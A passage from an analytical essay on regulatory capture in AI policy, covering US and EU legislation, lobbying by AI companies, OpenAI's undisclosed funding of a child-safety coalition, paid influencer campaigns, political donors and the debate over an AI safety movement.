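The American laws mostly spare startups. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would also place more requirements on larger developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, any developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and an annual audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to pay a licensed outside organisation to assess it continuously. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. One of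 the bill's sponsors said that it covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

Yandle looked for bootleggers in the detailed provisions of rules, and this Act's provisions mostly favour small companies. According to the summary, officials can raise the thresholds, but it mentions no power to lower them. If a small developer found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, officials might be unable to bring it under the Act.

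Legislators did make one change that could bring a newcomer under the rules. The June 2026 draft of the same proposal, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. It required a safety plan only from those with more than $500 million, according to ArcaMax. The July version dropped the revenue test for the basic duties, lowered it to $50 million for the safety plan, and added the test based on spending. A startup that has raised billions from investors but sells very little could now face the stricter rules. That may burden a new competitor, or it may be a sensible way to cover a company that can afford to train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

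### Did the big developers ask for costly rules?

The EU AI Act is the best test of Andreessen's theory because it covers small developers as well as large ones. A large developer that wanted to burden its rivals should have welcomed it. Instead, interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen an exemption for open-source models. These changes would also have helped the companies' rivals.

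Mistral's lobbying partly fits the theory. Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticised the technology industry, co-founded the company and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. This suggests that a small developer did fear the burden of the rules, but here the small company, rather than a larger competitor, had a politician ask for special treatment.

OpenAI provides the best evidence for Andreessen's view. In 2023 it called for the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Licences have long been used to keep competitors out of industries such as taxis and banking. Altman told senators that he didn't want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but a company trying to keep out competitors could say the same. However, OpenAI also lobbied in Brussels for lighter rules that year. Wei and colleagues note that many companies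 that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Altman may have wanted credit for being responsible without the expense of regulation, or he may have wanted licences and disliked the European law for other reasons.

Anthropic is a harder case because it supported SB 53, which became law. The law doesn't cover most startups, so a charge of capture has to be about Anthropic's large rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a big company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic already had its 2023 safety policy when SB 53 passed, but OpenAI and Google had published similar policies by 2024, so Anthropic can't have expected much of an advantage over them.

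In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would assess AI companies, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and no official could set standards for them. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

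Hashim also saw good points in the draft, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid of what the government might do to Anthropic than of a government too weak to restrain everyone. Whatever the motive, Anthropic's draft would have made audits cheap, while a bootlegger of Andreessen's type would have asked for audits that small companies couldn't afford.

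Andreessen could reply that startups escaped these laws because people like him complained, and that without those complaints the thresholds might have been lower and big developers more supportive. That's plausible for SB 1047, whose sponsor narrowed the bill after criticism from startups and investors. But it doesn't explain why large companies fought the EU AI Act or why three of them opposed SB 1047 after it exempted small developers. If those three were bootleggers, they passed up a rule their competitors hated. They may instead have opposed it because it would have cost them money or because they thought it was a bad law.

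No AI company was among the groups praising the FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Most were think tanks and safety groups, and two work on independent verification of AI systems. Auditors are the businesses most certain to profit from the bill, since it would require the biggest developers to hire them. If the bill has self-interested backers, auditors are obvious candidates, although they may also believe in audits.

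### Blocking rules instead of adding them

In the kind of capture Andreessen describes, new rules protect existing companies. Companies can also capture policy by weakening or blocking rules. Wei and colleagues count both as capture, provided that industry influence caused the outcome and the outcome harms the public.

The most ambitious attempt to block rules was the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In June 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Amodei called the ban "too blunt", as Biometric Update reported, and asked Congress to make developers disclose how they test powerful models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

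Supporters of federal rules then offered them in exchange for a narrower override of state laws. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet but thought the override made it worse than nothing. When the July version narrowed the override, he called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. The bill would still have replaced the transparency and auditing rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By December, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

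Replacing state laws with a single national law could help a small company that can't afford lawyers in fifty states. But overriding state laws becomes a way of blocking rules when the national law is much weaker than the laws it replaces, or when there is no national law.

Legislators also weakened their own proposals. SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers over catastrophes their models caused. After the fight over that bill, state legislators focused more on making developers publish their safety plans and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal rules accepts liability for severe harms. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint covers liability in a single principle, without a workable standard, even though the other duties need liability to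 have consequences.

Companies still disagreed. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. A month later, critics made much the same complaint about Anthropic's draft.

### What 17 experts were worried about

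Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, among them congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts most often named four ways in which the industry influences policy:

- Agenda-setting (15 interviews): companies persuade officials to worry about some problems and ignore others. They also warn that regulation would hand the AI race to China, or offer their voluntary policies as a model for the law.
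- Advocacy (13): lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners, and trade associations present the industry's view as a consensus. Industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.
- Academic capture (10): companies fund laboratories and supply computing power that universities can't afford. They can also promote researchers who already agree with them, which works without changing anybody's mind.
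- Information management (9): companies withhold what officials would need to know. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies didn't yet have enough business to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter because the billion-dollar cost of training a model already keeps most competitors out.

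The first of these reasons is weaker now that Congress is considering a tier for AI developers with over $5 billion in revenue. The interviews also took place before the main fight over SB 1047. Experts who work for governments and think tanks may be quicker to notice a missing rule than an excessive one. Even so, most of them didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy, so they seem less likely to be people who see capture everywhere.

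### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 tactics of regulatory capture, from lobbying and private meetings to hyping the technology, and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification for the tactics was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

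Each of the 249 instances is a tactic that someone found in an article, not a captured law, and Birhane and colleagues say that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Two of the most frequent tactics were disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, for example in disputes over copyright and privacy. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily influenced a policymaker.

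The choice of articles also affected the count. The researchers took 25 of them from their own collection of articles on regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles but in 3% of the other 75, which came from Reuters. They found the Reuters articles by searching headlines for terms including "antitrust" and the names of large technology companies, so stories about companies breaking the law were more likely to turn up.

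The articles were also hard to code. Two people read each one separately, and at first they chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 and had no tactic in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they couldn't agree on, but a different pair of readers might have reached a different total.

The study is least informative about Andreessen's claim. None of its 27 categories covers companies that support a strict rule to exclude rivals, so the researchers would have had trouble recording such a case. The Reuters articles also stop in March 2025, before California and New York passed their laws.

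### Which kind is more common?

The record shows that AI companies have put much more effort into blocking or weakening rules than into adding them. Large developers opposed SB 1047, lobbied to soften the EU AI Act and supported a ban on state rules. The clearest support for new rules came from Anthropic, which backed a law that exempts most small companies, and OpenAI, which backed a licensing system that Congress never created. No law in the table both had large developers' support and imposed costly requirements on small ones.

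It is harder to say whether the blocking amounts to capture, because Wei and colleagues' definition requires harm to the public. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. If he was right, the companies that lobbied against it helped the public, whatever their reasons. Andreessen's supporters can fairly make this point, but it also applies to new rules. If SB 53 makes people safer at a reasonable cost, Anthropic's support for it wasn't capture, even if Anthropic gained.

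Lobbying records could also miss bootleggers who work quietly on a bill's details. Companies won't have to report their spending on the December bills until January, and those reports will list the bills they lobbied on but not the sentences they wanted changed.

### How could governments resist capture?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI is especially prone to capture. The technology changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and those companies know far more than the officials who regulate them. Officials who realise this ask for expert advice, often from the companies themselves.

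Wei and colleagues therefore prioritize building expertise outside the industry. They want governments to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology fully and to invest in public computing infrastructure. They also want academics to have research money and computing power that don't come from AI companies. Finally, they want groups from outside the industry to be heard before anyone drafts a bill, because companies may have settled what the bill is about by the time a draft exists.

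They also suggest:

- disclosure of lobbyists' meetings and spending
- stricter rules for officials who move to AI companies, with better pay for those who stay
- watchdogs, public advocates and independent reviews of new rules.

Some of these remedies would probably achieve little by themselves. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough, and one thought publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Restrictions on changing jobs can also keep out the people who understand the technology best. Wei and colleagues offer no remedy for companies that deliberately delay the work of standards committees, and they call for more research.

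Auditors will also need oversight. The R Street Institute prefers private governance partly because it expects competing providers to be harder to capture. Wei and colleagues point out that an auditor who depends on AI companies for business may go easy on them. Bullock made the same objection to Anthropic's draft, predicting that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would instead license the organisations that assess the largest developers, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether those organisations were still independent of the industry.

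## How have politicians and political donors used fears about AI?

Besides lobbying legislators in private, a company can fund a public campaign that draws on an existing fear. OpenAI did this in California in early 2026, using the fear that chatbots harm children rather than the fear of extinction.

### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, apps and games for families, sponsored a California bill on companion chatbots in 2025. The bill would have stopped companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

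The nonprofit then decided to propose a ballot initiative. In December OpenAI filed a competing initiative, which largely repeated a chatbot law that Newsom had already signed, according to CalMatters (2026). Under the terms of both initiatives, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's version could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both.

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required AI companies to:

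- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone under 18
- pay for independent audits of risks to children, and report the results to the state's attorney general
- stop aiming advertisements at children, or selling their data without a parent's consent
- prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children or claiming to be sentient.

Common Sense Media (2026) called the measure the strongest of its kind in the country. It went well beyond OpenAI's first draft but dropped Common Sense's ban on children using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

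Other campaigners objected less to the protections than to what the Act might rule out. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two groups that had sponsored California's earlier technology laws wrote to legislators in February, arguing that the Act covered only "severe harms", left out emotional distress, and so would shield companies from liability. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said it would limit families' ability to sue. At the time, at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. The Act would also have amended the state constitution, and John Bennett, who runs one of the two groups, pointed out that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change it later. That could give a company that expects stricter laws in a few years a reason to spend heavily on the measure.

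On 1 April the San Francisco Standard revealed how the campaign had found its supporters. Three OpenAI lawyers had set up the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition as a political committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From*, retells the newspaper's findings about the coalition's emails. In February the coalition told child-safety groups that the measure was "sponsored by Common Sense", and named OpenAI only in the legally required small print of an attached flyer. By March the ballot measure was on hold, and the coalition was instead asking groups to endorse principles for AI child safety. Those emails didn't mention OpenAI, even in small print, and neither did the coalition's homepage or list of members.

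Fourteen organisations were on that list when the coalition went public on 17 March. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's connection to the coalition, and a third first heard of it when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" but did not go as far as saying that the coalition had lied. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, found out in time and refused to join. The emails also named some state Assembly members as collaborators, but those members told the Standard that they hadn't spoken to the coalition about any bill. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, thought the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

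OpenAI had publicly announced its support for the Act in January, but the coalition hid who had founded it and who paid for it. By March, the emails no longer mentioned the Act, so a busy charity director had little reason to connect the coalition with OpenAI. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* records that even a local television station described OpenAI as "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the coalition had existed first.

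### What did OpenAI and Common Sense want?

OpenAI didn't reply when Gizmodo (2026) asked about the coalition. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had already explained the appeal of working with Common Sense in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. He said the nonprofit had credibility with voters, legislators and parents, and that trust was important for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate". In Yandle's terms, he was explaining why a bootlegger wants a Baptist. Lehane may still care about children, since wanting a credible partner is compatible with sincere concern.

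Jim Steyer, who founded Common Sense, told KQED that he would use any strategy that got protections for children into law. His polling showed that large majorities of voters in every party supported such protections. He had just lost a bill to a veto and faced a well-funded rival initiative, so a compromise may have looked better than an expensive defeat. Bennett was still baffled, because campaigners normally start with a very strong initiative and use it to bargain with the legislature, but Steyer had bargained with OpenAI first, without his old allies.

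Critics have also suggested a more personal motive. Gizmodo and Zukas both hint that Sam Altman stood to gain from a law about age because he chairs World, a company whose identity checks can confirm a person's age. This evidence is weak, since the Act covered chatbots and OpenAI already estimates its users' ages with its own software. Zukas was also writing for a company that sells VPNs, which people use to get around age checks.

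OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of its motives. State senator Steve Padilla took up the cause with a new bill, SB 1119. According to *SB 1119* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill builds on the framework of the abandoned initiative and lets children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, sue for damages. The main industry associations opposed the bill unless legislators softened it, but OpenAI endorsed it in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). If the company had cared only about avoiding lawsuits, one would expect it to have joined the opposition.

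But the endorsement came on 31 August, when the bill had passed the Senate by 39 votes to none and was on its way to the governor. OpenAI gave up very little by supporting it then. O'Leary's post also devotes a surprising amount of space to ChatGPT's memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. The June version of the bill would have deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to keep them. That provision may be an example of Yandle's fine print.

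Newsom signed limits on teenagers' use of chatbots ten days later, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). In October a watchdog group tested the new ChatGPT for Teens, found that some of its safeguards didn't work as intended, and called the product an "unacceptable risk", ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised, watchdog group says* (2026) reported. The test results support Golin's complaint, in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), that Altman was offering "half-measures" to quiet public outrage, although a sincere company can also release faulty safeguards.

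On balance, OpenAI behaved much as an exploiter would. It fought the strict bill, copied an existing law to compete with the strict initiative, and hid its name from people who would have minded. It pushed hardest for child safety when someone else was about to write the rules, though the record doesn't show that its staff were indifferent to children.

### Paying influencers to worry about China

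Opponents of AI regulation also appeal to fear, warning that China will win the AI race. On 1 April 2026, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle posed in front of an American flag and told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country needed to invest in "American-made AI". She labelled the video an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. Lorenz (2026), in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, traced the money to a group called Build American AI.

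Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict AI rules. Just before the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future would put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections, while Build American AI would run advertisements for the industry's legislative agenda, chiefly federal rules in place of state ones. Strahle's video was cheerful and didn't mention China. Other parts of the campaign encouraged influencers to discuss how Chinese progress might threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

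The influencers resemble the hired speakers in the imaginary town, whose neighbours couldn't tell that the speakers were paid. Strahle's followers knew that she had a sponsor, but they couldn't allow for its interests. If they had known that investors in American AI companies were paying her to praise American AI, they might have dismissed the praise.

The fear of China may still be well founded, and the donors may be sincere. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir and a backer of Leading the Future, may well be seriously worried about Chinese AI. He would then be a mixed actor, as Amodei probably is. The influencers' motives are harder to judge, because someone who recommends vitamins one day and AI policy the next may believe in both, or may not have thought about either before receiving the brief.

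Some investors have gone further and suggested that China pays the Americans who protest against data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that this theory was spreading quickly among wealthy technology investors despite a lack of evidence, and that they couldn't directly link their projects' opponents to China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) does describe two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. But accounts that post about a debate aren't evidence that China pays people to protest.

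### The money on both sides

The best-known group on the other side is Public First Action. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025 after Leading the Future appeared. It campaigns for transparency rules, safeguards and limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million.

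| Group | Who pays | Known amount | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Lonsdale and others | over $140 million | Super PACs must report their donors |
| Build American AI | Tied to Leading the Future | millions of dollars | No duty to name donors; influencers didn't name the group |
| Public First Action | Anthropic and others | $20 million from Anthropic | No duty to name donors; Anthropic announced its gift |
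| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI | $10 million pledged | OpenAI's name in small print, then not at all |

Leading the Future has raised about seven times what Anthropic gave in February. This compares a whole network's fundraising with a single donation, so it exaggerates the gap between the two sides, but Leading the Future's side has probably still raised more.

The two networks look alike in other ways. Each has one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans. The four are called Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values, and none of the names refers to AI. Groups that warn about AI also tailor what they say. In 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit in Washington, began a six-figure advertising campaign with different messages for different political audiences. That isn't deceptive if the messages are all true, but the influencers'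 sponsors could make the same defense.

Disclosure distinguishes these cases better than money does. Anthropic publicly disclosed a large gift that it could legally have kept secret, which allowed critics to say that an AI company was buying friendly candidates and how much it had paid. OpenAI's partners in California learned of its role from a reporter. Anthropic's openness doesn't prove that its motives were better, since a gift that advertises a company's concern for safety is also good publicity.

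### Do rivals fund OpenAI's critics?

In 2025 OpenAI made much the same accusation against its opponents that the Standard later made against OpenAI. Several small groups, including Encode and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), had criticised its plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI suspected that competitors were behind them, in particular Elon Musk, who was suing the company. It sent the groups subpoenas and filed complaints about them.

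Ann O'Leary, then a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether their backers held shares in competitors worth billions. She is now the company's vice-president for global policy and wrote its endorsement of SB 1119. Her principle was good, but OpenAI's own coalition would not have met it a few months later.

OpenAI's evidence was weak. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* describes one example. The chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI took this as a possible link to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. The owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street, formerly called Tesla Street. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

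A denial doesn't settle the matter, and a nonprofit that won't list its donors invites suspicion. But Encode didn't seem to act like a group run by OpenAI's competitors afterwards. Nathan Calvin, who received one of the subpoenas, was among the sharpest critics of the bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. He said OpenAI seemed to have trouble believing that his colleagues "actually care about this". A cheque from Musk would have shown that Encode gained from its campaign, but OpenAI would have needed other evidence to show that Calvin was insincere.

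### Are the politicians opportunists?

A politician who takes up AI risk might be persuaded by the arguments or responding to polls. Someone who spoke about it before the public was worried is less likely to have been chasing votes. How a politician votes in Congress is also evidence of motive, since a vote there sometimes requires a political sacrifice and a speech rarely does.

Bernie Sanders took up the risk of extinction from AI fairly late. In October 2025 he published a report on the jobs AI might destroy, and in December he called for a halt to new data centres. He met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason's *Bernie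 Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) explains. By early December he was describing AI in the Senate as a "national emergency", according to Newsweek.

These dates fit opportunism reasonably well, because liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, and Sanders's warnings grew stronger over the same period. But he was meeting the most pessimistic researchers in the field seven months before Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction front-page news. Superintelligence was also a poor issue for winning votes, since existential risk came last in the Seismic poll, behind jobs, which he was already talking about.

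Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, began raising concerns about AI earlier. He questioned Altman at a Senate hearing in May 2023, and that September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body for powerful AI models. Conservatives' worry about extinction from AI has barely changed since then, so he hasn't been responding to growing concern among his voters. But he spoke up during the excitement over ChatGPT, when senators could easily get on television by talking about AI.

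Sanders and Hawley had both attacked large companies for years before they mentioned AI, so early statements are a less useful test of their sincerity than of Amodei's. Even if someone proved that superintelligence was impossible, Sanders would still want to restrain billionaires, and Hawley would still want to restrain technology companies. Each might believe everything he says about AI risk, but it is hard to tell from the record whether he fears AI or has found a new argument for restraints he already wanted.

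Votes are little better as evidence of what politicians believe. Leicht thinks that Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee turned popular support for AI regulation into the 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws in July 2025. Even Ted Cruz, who had written the ban, voted against it when he could see that he had lost, so the result is almost no evidence of what the other 98 senators believed.

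In the days before the vote, Blackburn agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws that protected children and performers. She abandoned the deal a day later, after criticism from people who wanted no ban at all. She seems to have cared about protecting children and performers throughout, and much less about state regulation of AI in general. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, had voted for the House bill that contained the original ban. Two weeks later she said that she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no. Carelessness explains the mismatch between her words and her vote at least as well as cynicism does.

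Sanders's bill hasn't come to a vote, so nobody has had to choose between it and something they wanted. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. If that ban ever looks likely to pass, its supporters' votes will be worth studying, because they will face donors who hate it.

Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" came about a week after Coxon resigned. Judged by timing, a senator who responds to the news will always look somewhat opportunistic, even if the news persuaded him.

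### Who signed the statement against Anthropic?

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

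Tegmark runs the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause on advanced AI, while Pinker has argued for years that fears of a machine takeover are confused. They could agree that Anthropic is unsafe only if they meant different things by "unsafe", or if they thought its conduct fell short of its own standards.

The accelerationists are more puzzling, because someone who thinks AI is harmless can't easily believe that one AI company is dangerous. They might think that a company that frightens the public about AI and then builds it deserves to be embarrassed. They might also have noticed that Anthropic is the large developer most willing to support new rules, and that damaging its reputation makes those rules less likely. In that case, they and the safety researchers would be like bootleggers and Baptists, except that the two groups would want opposite laws.

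With Anthropic's share sale approaching, its competitors could also gain from the statement. That isn't evidence that any of them was involved in it, and the broken promise to pause is on record regardless of who signed. The mixed list gave the signers breadth and publicity. It also gave Anthropic's defenders an easy reply, because they could ask what the signers wanted Anthropic to do and expect contradictory answers.

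### Should there be a mass movement?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and wants AI to be safe, had warned about such alliances in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leicht thinks the people who started a popular movement would soon lose control of it.

He argues that complicated arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn a crowd, so organisers will have to appeal to people who are worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies, and who will bring their own priorities. He adds that movements hold together by sticking to simple demands, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate every model above 10²⁵ operations, would by now be asking for something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners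 can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can measure their progress in deaths, but members of an AI movement would have no similar way to tell whether they had reduced the risk of extinction.

Leicht argues that a movement in that position will drift away from its original goal. Causes with wider appeal, such as hostility to technology companies or worry about the environment, could take it over, and he thinks this is more likely with a fairly populist election approaching in 2028. A sincere opponent of data centres could change the movement's direction just as well as someone exploiting it.

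Leicht also worries about trust. In his account, the ban on state laws failed because legislators believed that ordinary people had turned against it unprompted. A senator who hears from 5,000 angry callers treats them as a sample of what millions of others think, which matters more to him than their 5,000 votes. If he learns that a foundation recruited the callers, he can no longer use them to judge public opinion, and he may start to ignore genuine callers as well. Senior officials were already watching where AI safety money went. Leicht concedes in a footnote that PauseAI also campaigned against the ban, but says its part was tiny compared with Bannon's.

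Transformer made the opposite case in April 2026. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that Congress will pass something on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that organise will decide what is in it. On this view, the law won't address extinction if the people who fear it stay out, and because they can't outspend the industry, they need allies with votes. McCoy also thinks the people AI has already hurt will fight hardest. Leicht fears that other causes would push extinction off the agenda, but Transformer replies that extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns and may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. Leicht admitted to Transformer that there is a wide gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and said, "I don't have a solution to it".

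On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack at once. Leicht had predicted that the public would blame moderate groups for a movement's worst members, especially if they shared its funders. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism produced little violence of this kind. The Center for AI Safety had already faced the problem on a smaller scale. It parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to speak to the public, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn" the labs down. He said he regretted the words. Both sides can cite the attack on Altman's house, but a single attack by someone on the edge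 of a small group can't show which side is right.

Events in Congress have so far fit McCoy's view better than Leicht's. By December 2026 the three main federal bills all dealt with dangerous frontier models, and none had become a general list of complaints about technology companies. But the bills don't test Leicht's prediction, which was about what a large movement would do. The movement he feared is still small, and the bills may owe more to alarmed insiders such as Coxon than to marches.

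Leicht would replace the broad movement with narrow groups that represent particular constituencies. His model is Encode, which paired its young members with laws against child sexual abuse material. He expects such groups to resist capture, but the evidence from California is mixed. OpenAI used the names of groups like these, some of which were too small or too busy to check who was writing to them. Narrow groups also did most of the work of stopping the ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and they knew enough about child-safety law to see what it lacked. A crowd that had turned out for children in general might have supported it.

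## What happened when companies profited from environmental and health campaigns?

OpenAI's ballot measure never reached the voters, so nobody knows how well it would have protected children. For some older campaigns, there are decades of results to examine. Coal smoke, ozone-destroying chemicals and cigarettes were all real dangers, and in each case a company stood to gain from the campaign against them. Because the dangers were real, the question is how the company's interest affected the remedy.

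### Scrubbers and high-sulphur coal

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. A power company could meet the limit by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the chimney gases, or by buying low-sulphur coal, much of it from the West. Buying low-sulphur coal was often cheaper, which worried producers of high-sulphur coal in Appalachia and the Midwest.

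Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, and the EPA wrote the detailed rule two years later. Joskow and Schmalensee explain in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* that a new plant still had to stay under 1.2 pounds, but it also had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide its coal would otherwise release, or 70% if its emissions ended up below 0.6 pounds.

Suppose a company can buy local coal that would release 6.6 pounds, or western coal that would release 1.2. Under the 1971 rule, the western coal needs no scrubber. Under the new rule, the company must remove 90% of the emissions from the local coal, which leaves 0.66 pounds, or 70% from the western coal, which leaves 0.36. It has to build a scrubber either way, so it has much less reason to pay for cleaner coal from Wyoming.

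Environmentalists had asked for something like this. The Sierra Club, one of America's oldest environmental groups, and part of the Navajo Tribe petitioned the EPA for a stricter standard in 1976, according to Resources for the Future. Environmentalists had sensible reasons to like scrubbers. Crandall, in *An Acid Test for Congress?*, points out that a power company can't fake installing a $200 million machine, and that a new government is unlikely to have it removed.

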